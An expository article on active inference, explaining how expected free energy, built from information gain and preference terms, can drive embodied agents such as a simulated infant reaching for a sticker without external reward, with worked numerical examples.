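# Expected free energy as an internal drive for embodied agents without external reward

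## Background: agents that predict their senses and act on the predictions

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, and some robotics researchers now use it to build machines. According to the theory, an agent (an animal, a robot or a simulated body) has a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations, and it acts to bring about the sensations it expects. It chooses among actions by minimising expected free energy, a score it computes from its own model. Computing this score doesn't require external reward, so researchers have proposed it as an internal drive for agents that receive none.

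*Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) uses an infant with a sticker on its arm as its model of behaviour without external reward. The infant feels the sticker, reaches across with the other hand and pulls at it. An internal drive would have to explain this kind of behaviour, and real infants do much the same from an early age. *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face* (Chinn, Noonan and colleagues, 2019) followed 24 infants from just under two months to eleven months of age. The researchers taped a small vibrating disc to one of eight places on the infant's face for about 30 seconds, or until the infant removed it. The infants touched the disc in 779 of 1,763 trials, and as they grew older they used the hand more often and a closed fist less often. According to *Learning body models*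 (2022), infants reach targets near the mouth and chin from two months but targets on the elbow only at about nine months, and the arm with the target often moves to help the reaching hand.

Reflex may partly drive the movement. Frogs and cats wipe or scratch at irritated skin without planning, and Chinn and colleagues could not exclude a similar mechanism behind the earliest reaches to the face. Reflex explains the later reaches less well. In *Reaching to the Self*, a study of 78 infants aged 7 to 21 months, the infants mostly used the hand on the same side for targets on the head and the opposite hand for targets on the arm, which that arm's own hand cannot reach.

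### The answer from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error, offers a ready answer: the infant reaches because reaching has paid, or because the infant predicts that it will pay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard form. An agent observes its surroundings, updates an internal state and chooses an action by a rule. The agent's goal is to find the rule with the largest expected sum of rewards,

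V = E( R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ),

where R is the reward function, a single number for taking action a in state s, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Reinforcement learning researchers call the rule a policy. In active inference the same word means a candidate sequence of actions.

A programmer who wanted a simulated infant to reach for the sticker could award one point whenever its hand touched it, and a learning algorithm would probably produce the reach in time. But the sticker would then matter to the infant only because the programmer chose to reward touching it. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) argues that it is very hard for a person to design a reward function that gives the right behaviour in every condition a robot will meet, and that the agent has no principled way to settle doubts about whether the function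 is right. De Vries grants that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty and exploration, though often through extra components.

An agent can compute its rewards internally. In Murphy's picture it does so by comparing its state with its goal, and an infant's brain presumably also computes its own rewards. This weakens a contrast that *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) draws between reinforcement learning and active inference. The paper treats the reward in reinforcement learning as part of the environment, so that every new environment must supply its own, whereas an active inference agent takes its preferences with it. Where the rewards or preferences come from matters more than where they are located, and that question applies to active inference too, because a designer can write an agent's preferences just as easily as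 its rewards.

### Models, beliefs and surprise

In this literature, an observation is what the agent's senses deliver at one moment, including touch and the felt position of the limbs, such as the pressure on the infant's forearm. The sticker is a hidden state, a fact about the body or its surroundings that causes observations but can only be inferred from them. The agent links the two with a generative model, which *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2018) defines as a probabilistic specification of how consequences follow from causes. The model covers how likely each hidden state is initially, how states change when the agent acts, and how likely each observation is in each state. The model's states need not match the actual states of the world. Mazzaglia and colleagues stress that the model's states are there to account for sensations, and that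 two agents may divide up the same world differently.

A belief here is a probability distribution over hidden states and implies nothing about conscious thought. De Vries illustrates the idea with a number between 1 and 100 on the back of a blackboard. Before the board turns, a student's belief gives each number a probability of 1/100. Afterwards it gives the number on the board a probability of 1, although the number itself has not changed. Bayes' rule says how a belief should move when the evidence is less decisive:

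p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o).

Here p(s) is the prior, the belief before the observation, and p(s | o) is the posterior, the belief after it. The prior can strongly affect the posterior. In de Vries's example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 95% of cases but also comes out positive for 15% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being ill.

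The same reasoning applies to the sticker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the infant's model gives a sticker on the arm a prior probability of 0.1. The infant feels touch on that spot with probability 0.9 if a sticker is there, and with probability 0.1 if not, because a sleeve or a blanket can produce the same feeling. The total probability of touch is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. When the infant feels touch, its belief in a sticker should rise from 0.1 to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

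Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(o). It measures how improbable the observation was and may have little to do with the feeling of surprise. An observation that was certain has a surprise of zero, and the touch on the arm has a surprise of −ln 0.18, or 1.71 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The theory also needs a measure of how far one belief lies from another, and for this it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

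KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) ).

The sum runs over the hidden states. The result is zero when q and p agree everywhere and positive otherwise. When the infant's belief in a sticker rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9), or 0.51 nats. Swapping the two beliefs gives 0.37 nats, so the divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the everyday sense.

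### Variational free energy

With a single sticker that is either there or not, the sum behind p(o) has two terms. In realistic models it has far more. De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, about the number of electrons in the universe. An agent with such a model cannot compute its surprise exactly. It also cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly, because the same sum is the denominator.

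Variational inference, a method with roots in statistical physics, replaces the sum with a search. The agent starts from an approximate belief q(s) of some manageable form and adjusts it until one number is as low as it will go. That number is the variational free energy,

F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o, s) ),

where p(o, s) is the probability that the generative model gives to the observation and the state together. The agent has everything the formula needs, namely its own belief and its own model. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting p(o, s), and each brings out something different about F. Splitting it as p(s | o) p(o) gives

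F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The divergence in front of it cannot fall below zero, so the free energy F is an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal only when q is the exact Bayesian posterior. As the search lowers F, the agent's belief approaches that posterior, although the agent never computes it directly.

Splitting p(o, s) as p(o | s) p(s) gives

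F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s).

The first term here is the complexity, the amount by which the agent has had to move away from its prior. The second is the accuracy, which measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. Low free energy therefore means a good explanation of the sensation at a small cost in changed beliefs. The infant's touch observation shows the trade:

| Belief that there is a sticker | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
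|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged from the prior) | 0.00 | −2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 (the Bayesian answer) | 0.51 | −1.20 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 (near certainty) | 1.76 | −0.33 | 2.08 |

Ignoring the touch lowers the accuracy of the infant's beliefs, and becoming nearly certain raises their complexity. Either response leaves free energy 0.37 nats above its minimum of 1.71 nats, which equals the surprise. De Vries interprets this excess as a cost of inference. Under this interpretation, a crude model that the agent can reason with well may reach a lower free energy than a better model that is too hard to use. This matters for a robot with limited power and time.

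### Perception, action and the future

In this scheme, perception is the change of belief that lowers the infant's free energy from 2.08 to 1.71. Free energy can go no lower at that moment because the touch has already happened. As Friston and colleagues point out, beliefs cannot change sensory input, so only action can lower the surprise itself. If the infant peels off the sticker and the touch stops, the new observation has a probability of 0.82 under the original prior and a surprise of 0.20.

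That comparison holds the prior fixed, but the prior would change in an agent that kept updating its beliefs. If the infant does not move and the sticker stays on, the belief of 0.5 becomes the prior for the next moment, and a second touch raises it to 0.9. The third touch then has a surprise of 0.20, the same as for the bare arm. The agent can therefore reduce its surprise by getting used to the sticker as well as by removing it. To explain why the infant reaches for the sticker, the theory must also give the agent some expectations about its own sensations that passing evidence does not change. These might concern blood sugar for an animal, or battery charge for a robot.

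Mazzaglia and colleagues trace these ideas to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who held that people perceive by unconsciously inferring the causes of their sensations. Friston put forward the free energy principle some twenty years ago as an account of the brain, and later extended it to living things and other systems that keep their form over time. According to the principle, such systems behave as if they were minimising variational free energy. This rests on assumptions about their physics, including that a boundary of sensory and active states separates the inside of the system from the outside. De Vries notes that reading the internal states as beliefs is an interpretation that the physics does not require. Friston has compared the principle to the principle of stationary action in mechanics, which no experiment could refute, and has said that the testable claims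 are hypotheses about how brains carry out the free energy principle.

In active inference, perception and action both serve to minimise free energy. A robot builder can use it while leaving the physics aside, because the builder programs the model and the minimisation into the machine. Whether the robot works well is then an engineering question. De Vries, an advocate of the approach, concedes that most of its claimed advantages have support only from small-scale experiments.

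Variational free energy, F, scores a belief against an observation, o, that the agent already has. An infant deciding whether to reach for the sticker must compare actions it has not yet taken, such as bringing the other hand across, rubbing the arm against the chair or leaving the sticker alone. None of these has produced an observation, so F cannot be computed for them. The agent can, however, run its generative model forward under each policy and predict the observations that would probably follow. Active inference uses expected free energy to score these predictions.

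## How expected free energy scores an action

Suppose the infant feels a light touch on its forearm and cannot tell whether it fell on the left or the right side. It assigns each side a probability of 0.5. The infant can look at the arm or keep still. If it looks, it receives a signal, "left" or "right", that is correct 90% of the time. If it keeps still, it receives a blank, wherever the touch fell. These numbers are invented, like those for the sticker.

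To score an action, the agent needs three distributions. It starts with its predicted belief about the hidden state, q(s | π), where π stands for the policy. Neither looking nor keeping still moves the touch, so this belief stays at 0.5 for each side. The agent then passes the belief through its generative model to get the predicted observations:

q(o | π) = Σ p(o | s) q(s | π).

If the infant looks, it should expect "left" and "right" with probability 0.5 each. If it keeps still, it should expect the blank with certainty. (Strictly, the hidden state also includes whether the infant is looking. The infant knows this, so the sums can leave it out.)

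The remaining distribution is the preferred prior, p̃(o), which gives high probability to the observations the agent favours. The tilde distinguishes it from the model's ordinary probability of an observation, which predicts what will happen. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often use one symbol for both, although the two usually differ.

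For a single future moment, Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, defines expected free energy as

G(π) = E( ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

Here E is the average over the pairs of states and observations that the agent predicts under the policy. The distribution p̃(o, s) is a version of the generative model with the agent's preferences built in. It combines the preferred prior over observations with the belief the agent would hold about the state after each observation. If a policy has several steps, the agent adds up their scores, and a lower total is better.

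### Information gain and the preference term

The definition does not show what kind of behaviour a low score produces, but a few lines of algebra do. The first step writes p̃(o, s) as the preferred prior times the exact Bayesian posterior, p(s | o, π):

G(π) = E( ln q(s | π) − ln p(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o) ).

An agent with a large model has to use its approximate posterior, q(s | o, π), instead:

G(π) ≈ E( ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o) ).

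The average over pairs can now proceed in two stages, over states for each observation and then over observations. For a fixed observation, the average of ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. Averaging over observations then gives

G(π) ≈ − Σ q(o | π) KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) − Σ q(o | π) ln p̃(o).

The sum containing the divergence is the information gain, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The sum containing p̃(o) is the preference term, the expected log probability of the predicted observations under the preferred prior. Both carry a minus sign, so a policy scores well if the agent expects to learn from it or to get observations it prefers. Many papers call the information gain epistemic or intrinsic value and the preference term pragmatic or extrinsic value.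 *Planning and navigation as active inference* (Kaplan and Friston, 2018) adds a term for what the agent would learn about how the world works.

The divergence in the information gain lowers expected free energy, G, whereas in variational free energy it is the complexity term and raises the total. Because of this sign change, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that G is not simply variational free energy extended to future time steps. They do not object to using G to encourage exploration.

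Putting the approximate posterior in place of the exact one also removes a term. Millidge and colleagues restore it:

G(π) = − information gain − preference term + Σ q(o | π) KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ p(s | o, π) ).

The extra term, called the posterior approximation error, is a divergence and cannot be negative. The shorter formula is therefore a lower bound on the full score, and the two agree only when the agent's inference is exact. An agent that interprets evidence badly will rate a policy too favourably, because it counts on learning things that it will get wrong. *Mind Dreamer* (2026), a paper about agents that plan by imagining, explicitly assumes inference that is "amortized or ideal". In amortised inference, a trained network produces the belief in one pass, without a fresh search for each observation. Such a network may be far from ideal early in training, when the agent most needs to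 explore.

With two possible states, the infant can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the error is zero. If it looks and receives the signal "left", its belief in the left side rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5), or 0.368 nats. The signal "right" moves the belief equally far in the other direction, so the information gain from looking is 0.368 nats. The blank is equally likely whichever side was touched, so keeping still gives no information.

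Suppose first that the infant has flat preferences, with a probability of one third for each of the three observations. The preference term is then ln(1/3), or −1.099, for both actions, and only the information gain separates them. If the infant instead favours the blank, with preferences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the order reverses:

| Preferred prior ("left", "right", blank) | Action | Information gain | Preference term | G |
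|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Look | 0.368 | −1.099 | 0.731 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Keep still | 0 | −1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Look | 0.368 | −1.609 | 1.241 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Keep still | 0 | −0.511 | 0.511 |

With flat preferences, the infant looks because looking provides information. If it prefers the blank three times as much as either signal, it does not look. The two actions tie when it prefers the blank 1.45 times as much as each signal, because ln 1.45 is 0.37, the information gain from looking. Both quantities are in nats, so one nat of information gain offsets a difference of one nat in log preference.

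The information gain also shrinks as the infant learns. After one signal of "left", the gain from a second look is only 0.146 nats, so the infant would stay still if it preferred a blank 1.16 times as much as each signal.

### Risk and ambiguity

Many papers write the same score in another way, and the step from one form to the other uses only Bayes' rule. Rearranged, the rule says that

q(s | π) / q(s | o, π) = q(o | π) / p(o | s).

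Taking logarithms and substituting the right-hand side into the formula for G gives

G(π) = E( ln q(o | π) − ln p(o | s) − ln p̃(o) ).

The terms in q(o | π) and p̃(o) combine into a divergence, and the term in p(o | s) becomes an average entropy:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o) ) + Σ q(s | π) H( p(o | s) ).

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. H is the entropy, the average surprise of the observations that a given state produces, and its expected value is the ambiguity. The substitution keeps the two forms equal only if observations depend on the policy solely through the hidden state, the condition under which Champion and colleagues prove the equality. Van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) state the remaining assumptions in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*. The agent's predictions must follow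 its observation model, and its approximate posterior must be close to the exact one.

The flat preferences provide a check. For looking, the risk is ln(0.5 / (1/3)), or 0.405, and the ambiguity is 0.325, the entropy of a signal that is correct 90% of the time. Their sum is 0.731, allowing for rounding. For keeping still, the risk is ln 3, or 1.099, and the ambiguity is zero.

The uninformative action has the lower ambiguity, but ambiguity is only one part of the information gain. Corva explains that the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. For looking, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The entropy of the predicted observations enters the risk with a minus sign, so the two parts of the information gain sit in different terms of the expected free energy. A blank that always comes has no ambiguity but tells the infant nothing, and the penalty for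 this appears in the risk. In other environments, ambiguity alone is a good guide. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent whose observations away from a food source are like coin flips, with maximum entropy. Minimising ambiguity therefore sends the agent towards food, where it can best resolve its uncertainty.

Some papers define the agent's preferences over hidden states and measure risk as the divergence between q(s | π) and a preferred distribution p̃(s). Millidge and colleagues describe this version as mathematically equivalent to G. Champion and colleagues show that in general it is only an upper bound on G, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) arrives at a similar inequality. The gap is the average divergence between the belief the agent would reach after an observation and the belief its preferences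 imply for that observation, so the two versions are equal when those beliefs match. Champion and colleagues add that minimising the bound also minimises G, but this does not follow if the gap differs between policies, because the policy with the lowest bound may not have the lowest G.

A designer therefore has to decide whether to set preferences over states or over observations. In the infant's case there are four possible states, depending on whether it is looking and where the touch fell. Flat preferences over these states give 0.25 to each signal and 0.5 to the blank, because both states in which the infant keeps still produce a blank. The infant then keeps still, whereas flat preferences over observations made it look. Some preferred priors over observations also have no corresponding prior over states. Champion and colleagues give the example of a signal that is correct 60% of the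 time. An agent can prefer to see one signal 80% of the time, but solving for the matching distribution over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

### From scores to choices

Active inference treats the choice of a policy as one more thing to infer. The agent forms a belief about which policy it is going to follow, and Millidge and colleagues show that the belief with the lowest free energy falls off exponentially with G. The function that does this is the softmax:

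P(π) = exp( −ζ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −ζ G(π′) ),

where the sum runs over all the candidate policies π′. The number ζ is the precision. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, it expresses the agent's confidence in its beliefs about policies, and the paper mentions a suggestion that dopamine from the midbrain plays this part in the brain. Kaplan and Friston let the agent infer the precision along with everything else.

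With a precision of 1 and flat preferences, the infant looks with probability 0.59 and keeps still with probability 0.41. When it favours the blank, the probability of looking drops to 0.33. With flat preferences, a precision of 4 would raise the probability of looking to 0.81. A precision of zero would make the two actions equally likely whatever their scores. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the flat-preference score of 0.731 for looking affects the probabilities only by being 0.368 lower than the score for keeping still.

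The full rule can contain two more quantities. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) applies the softmax to −E − F − G, where E is a prior bias towards certain policies and F is the variational free energy of each policy given what the agent has observed so far. F matters when the agent has already begun to act and some policies explain its recent observations better than others. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* uses the softmax of −G before the evidence arrives and the softmax of −G − F afterwards. The infant has not begun either action, so F is the same for both and cancels.

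### Listing every policy

In a small discrete world, the agent can score every policy by multiplying tables of numbers. Kaplan and Friston set out the usual tables, where A holds the probability of each observation in each state, B the probability of each next state for every action, C the preferences and D the initial belief. To score a one-step policy, the agent multiplies its current belief by the B table for that action, which gives q(s | π), and multiplies the result by A, which gives q(o | π). It then compares q(o | π) with C to get the risk and averages the entropies of A's columns to get the ambiguity. For a longer policy, the agent repeats these steps, starting each time from the state belief it last predicted.

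The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, which makes it hard to evaluate them all. Two actions over ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and five actions give nearly ten million. In many implementations a person therefore supplies the list. Van de Laar and colleagues describe the candidates as a finite set provided by the user, and Friston and colleagues concede that having to specify policies in advance limits how far the method can scale. Kaplan and Friston gave the simulated subjects in their maze only short policies and had them work towards subgoals within reach. Other researchers search the tree of action sequences selectively. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe pruning branches that have become very improbable, and Champion and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising branches while still trying neglected ones.

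A list of fixed sequences also cannot represent a plan in which a later action depends on what the agent observes in the meantime, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out. Suppose the infant can look and then reach for one side of its arm. With the sequence "look, then reach left", it reaches left whatever the signal is, so it finds the correct spot half the time. Looking and then reaching for the side the signal indicates succeeds 90% of the time, but no fixed sequence describes that plan.

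*Sophisticated Inference* describes a slot machine with three arms. Either the left or the right arm increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player does not know which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the better arm. A player who has committed to the left or right arm cannot switch. Every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so a player who scores sequences by payoff alone has no reason to pull the middle arm. Expected free energy gives the player a reason, because the middle arm provides the most information. But the ordinary version of the score counts only that information and leaves out the winnings it makes possible.

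Friston and colleagues correct this by scoring each action recursively. For every observation that could follow an action, the agent works out what it would then believe, scores its next actions under that belief, and adds the average of those later scores to the first action's score. In the slot machine, this makes the middle arm look even better, since either answer leads to a safe choice. Because the tree branches over observations as well as actions, the agent evaluates only branches with a high enough probability.

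### Continuous worlds and learned models

A robot's joint angles and camera images do not fit into small tables, but if the model is simple enough, the agent can still compute G from a formula. Corva considers a single quantity with Gaussian uncertainty, where the information gain from one measurement is ½ ln( (v + r) / r ), with v the variance of the agent's prediction and r the variance of the sensor's noise. When actions only shift the position and r is constant, every action has the same gain, so the agent has no reason to explore. If r instead grows with distance x as 1 + x², an agent that expects to be at position 0 gains 0.55 nats from a measurement, and one that moves to position 2 gains 0.17 nats.

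For agents that see through a camera or control a whole body, researchers train neural networks as the generative model and call the result a world model. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe three components. An encoder computes a belief about the current state after receiving the new observation. A dynamics network predicts the same state from the previous state and the action alone. A decoder reconstructs the observation from the state. The networks train on stored records of an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. The training loss is variational free energy, with the dynamics network's prediction as the prior and the encoder's belief as the posterior. Training usually alternates with collecting experience.

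A common design is the recurrent state-space model. It splits the hidden state into a memory, which a recurrent network carries from step to step, and a random part that represents what the agent cannot predict. Once the agent has trained the model, it can simulate sequences of states without acting in the world. Starting from its current belief, it chooses an action, draws the next state from the dynamics network, and repeats these steps any number of times. The agent can then score each state in this imagined sequence, called a rollout, with G.

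One way to use rollouts is to sample many action sequences, score each one and execute the first action of the best. Planning of this kind starts again at every step. The alternative is to train two more networks, an actor and a critic, an arrangement that comes from reinforcement learning. The actor receives a state and returns probabilities for actions, so it is a "policy" in the reinforcement learning sense of a rule. The critic estimates the total G that the agent will accumulate from a given state and action onwards. Mazzaglia and colleagues write the total as a recursion:

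G_total(s, a) = G(s, a) + γ E( G_total(s′, a′) ).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the actor chooses there, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which stops the sum from growing without limit. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for one step with the score of that step plus its discounted estimate for the next. The actor learns to favour actions for which the critic's estimate is low. Neither network has to evaluate every action sequence, and the critic's estimate includes steps beyond the end of the rollout.

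After training, the actor responds in a single pass, which suits a robot that must act many times a second. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare it to a habit and warn that habits fail when something rare and unexpected happens. Hybrid systems use the actor to suggest promising actions and then search among them.

The preference term is fairly easy to compute in a rollout, especially if the designer states the preferences over the model's internal states, so that the agent need not decode each one into an image. Information gain is harder to compute because it compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and an imagined rollout contains no real observations. The agent could generate an observation with the decoder and feed it to the encoder, but doing so at every step takes a lot of computation, and world models that never reconstruct observations have no decoder. According to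 *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), no current world model of the joint-embedding predictive type, which predicts internal representations instead of images, computes the information gain about states.

As a substitute, the agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) has several networks make the same prediction and treats their disagreement as a sign that there is something to learn. The paper also reports that during rollouts, the states that the dynamics network imagines without observations can lose information that matters for the task, although the encoder's states contain it. Scoring a rollout correctly does not make up for this missing information.

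Disagreement between networks is not measured in nats, so information no longer trades off against preference at a fixed rate. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that the parts of G can have very different scales, and that weighting them changes the agent's behaviour. If a designer halved the information gain in the infant's case, the infant would stop looking once it preferred a blank 1.20 times as much as each signal, rather than 1.45 times.

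## The information-seeking part

An infant can feel a touch without knowing which arm it fell on. It can also be missing knowledge of how its own body works, for instance because it has never tensed a certain muscle. The information gain in expected free energy can cover both kinds of uncertainty, but the formula so far has dealt only with hidden states, such as the side of the touch. The wider formula adds the model's parameters, θ, the numbers that determine how hidden states change and how they produce observations.

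Before an observation, the agent's belief about states and parameters together is q(s | π) q(θ). Afterwards it is q(s | o, π) q(θ | s, o, π). Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so the information gain splits into two quantities:

state information gain = Σ q(o | π) KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) )

parameter information gain = Σ q(o, s | π) KL( q(θ | s, o, π) ‖ q(θ) ).

A policy's expected free energy falls by the information the agent expects to gain about states and about model parameters. Kaplan and Friston call the gain about states "salience" and the gain about parameters "novelty". They describe a novel situation as a chance to find out what would happen "if I did that".

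### Locating a touch and learning to move an arm

Looking at the arm gives state information, and the gain was 0.368 nats for a signal that is correct 90% of the time. Trying out a muscle gives parameter information. Suppose the infant considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a new muscle command that is meant to bring its hand to the opposite forearm. If the first attempt works, high rates become more plausible than low ones, and the divergence between the new belief and the old is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats. A failure moves the belief equally far towards low rates, so the first attempt has a parameter information gain of 0.193 nats.

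Kaplan and Friston represent beliefs of this sort as counts of how often each outcome has occurred. Each additional count changes the belief less than the one before. If the command really works nine times in ten, the gain shrinks like this:

| Attempts so far | Successes | Estimated success rate | Parameter information gain from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.038 |
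| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.005 |

After a hundred attempts, the infant still can't tell whether the next one will work. But it knows the failure rate, so another attempt teaches it almost nothing.

State information goes out of date faster than parameter information. When a new touch arrives, the infant is again unsure of the side, and looking is again worth 0.368 nats. What it learned about the muscle command remains useful for later reaches, at least until its arm has grown enough to change the result.

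State information gain is zero if the infant already knows which arm was touched, or if its senses respond in the same way to both possibilities, as the eyes do in complete darkness. Parameter information gain is zero once the infant has learned the effects of its movements. It is also zero for an agent that keeps a single best estimate of each parameter and no measure of its uncertainty, as an ordinary neural network does. Such an agent would see no value in testing a wrong estimate. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) explain in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* that an agent that keeps a distribution over its parameters can identify its "known unknowns" and act to resolve them.

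In a world the infant has mastered, where it knows the current state and the effect of every movement, both gains are zero for every policy. If its preferences are flat, the preference term is also the same for every policy, so the softmax gives all policies equal probability and the infant moves at random. A changing world delays this, because each change gives the infant something to find out, even if the change is noise that no agent could learn to predict. But information seeking alone can't explain why an infant that has already located a sticker and can already control its arm keeps pulling at the sticker.

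### Which observations count

The agent's own model determines which observations are informative. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally probable in every state the agent considers possible does not change its beliefs. Suppose a light flashes while the infant is wondering which arm was touched. If its model gives the flash a probability of 0.01 whichever arm was touched, the flash has a surprise of 4.6 nats and an information gain of zero. In *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2019) trace this contrast to two definitions of information. Claude Shannon's measure depends on how unpredictable an outcome is, whereas Itti and Baldi's "Bayesian surprise" depends on how far the outcome shifts the observer's beliefs. Expected free energy uses the second, averaged over the outcomes the agent predicts.

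The hidden states in the model determine what can be relevant. If the infant's model distinguishes left from right and nothing else, the colour of the sticker carries no information. If the model also has a state for whether the object is a sticker or a fold in the sleeve, colour may become worth a look. A designer who chooses the hidden states therefore decides part of what the agent will be curious about, even without specifying a task. Kaplan and Friston mention a further level of exploration, at which the agent resolves doubts about which model is right. This would somewhat reduce the designer's influence.

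What is relevant can also depend on the situation. Mirza and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which Alfred Yarbus showed people a painting of a family. Viewers looked mostly at clothing and furniture when he asked about the family's material circumstances, and mostly at faces when he asked about the people's ages. In Mirza and colleagues' model, the context changes the precision of each kind of observation, meaning how reliably it indicates the hidden state. Precision here usually acts as an exponent on the probabilities p(o | s), which the model then rescales to add up to 1. If a context halved the precision of the infant's 90% signal, the signal would be correct only 75% of the time, and the gain from looking would drop from 0.368 to 0.131 nats. At a precision of zero, the gain would be zero.

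When judging ages, the simulated viewer ignores furniture because it expects, before looking, to learn nothing from it. Mirza and colleagues also suggest that a failure to adjust precision to context might explain unusual patterns of exploration in autism and anxiety. Their simulations imitate these patterns but cannot confirm the explanation. There is more direct evidence that brains compute something like expected information gain. They cite recordings in monkeys in which the activity of parietal neurons reflected the information that a planned eye movement would bring, separately from any expected reward.

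### Information on the way to food

In 2015, Friston and others used a T-shaped maze to show how information seeking can serve a preference. A rat starts at the junction. Food is in the left or right arm, and a cue at the bottom of the stem shows which. The rat has two moves and can't leave either arm once it enters.

In an example with invented numbers, the rat gives each arm a 0.5 probability of being correct. The correct arm yields food 90% of the time and the other arm 10% of the time, while the cue is always right. The rat's preferred prior makes food e² (about 7.4) times as probable as a neutral observation such as the cue, and an empty arm 7.4 times less probable. So food adds 2 to the preference term relative to a neutral observation, and an empty arm subtracts 2.

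An arm chosen blindly has a preference term of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the same as the cue. A rat that scored its first move by preference alone would have no reason to go to the cue. But the cue resolves the rat's uncertainty completely, for an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Entering an arm also reduces its uncertainty, since finding food suggests that this is the correct arm, but the gain is only 0.368 nats. If the rat compares plans that all end in an arm, their second moves score the same, and the plans that begin with the cue lead by 0.325 nats. At a precision of 1, the rat would start with the cue 58% of the time.

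After visiting the cue, the rat scores its options again. The information gain is now zero everywhere, and the preference term is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 for the correct arm and −1.6 for the other. A rat that enters the correct arm finds food 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a rat that chose an arm without visiting the cue. If the rat knows from the start where the food is, the cue offers no information, so the rat has good reason to go straight to the arm.

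Whether the rat visits the cue *for the sake of* the food is less clear. If its hunger doubled, from +2 and −2 to +4 and −4, the cue would still lead by 0.325 nats. A cue that revealed tomorrow's weather would have the same lead, provided the rat's model had a state for the weather. As with the slot machine, only the recursive score from *Sophisticated Inference* connects the cue to the food. Under this score, going to the cue first is worth 0.693 + 1.6 = 2.293, while entering an arm and staying there is worth 0.368 + 0.146 = 0.514. The cue's lead grows to 1.78 nats, or 3.38 for the hungrier rat. The weather cue leads by only 0.55, so most of the original cue's appeal now comes from the food.

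### Looking around a hidden scene

In *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction*, Heins, Mirza and colleagues (2020) studied a task in which an agent has to move its eyes several times before it can answer. They built on an earlier task by Mirza and others, in which two pictures are hidden in a two-by-two grid of squares. A square shows its contents only while the agent looks at it. The agent has to decide whether the scene is "flee", "feed" or "wait". In the "flee" scene, a cat and a bird are side by side, in either row and in either order.

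The agent needs to see more than one square, because the answer depends on which pictures appear together and how they are arranged. Under expected free energy, it looks next at the square that should change its belief the most. If it finds a cat at the top left and suspects "flee", it expects a bird at the top right, so looking there is a good test. Once it has seen both animals, it knows the scene, and looking at the remaining squares would give it no more information about the answer.

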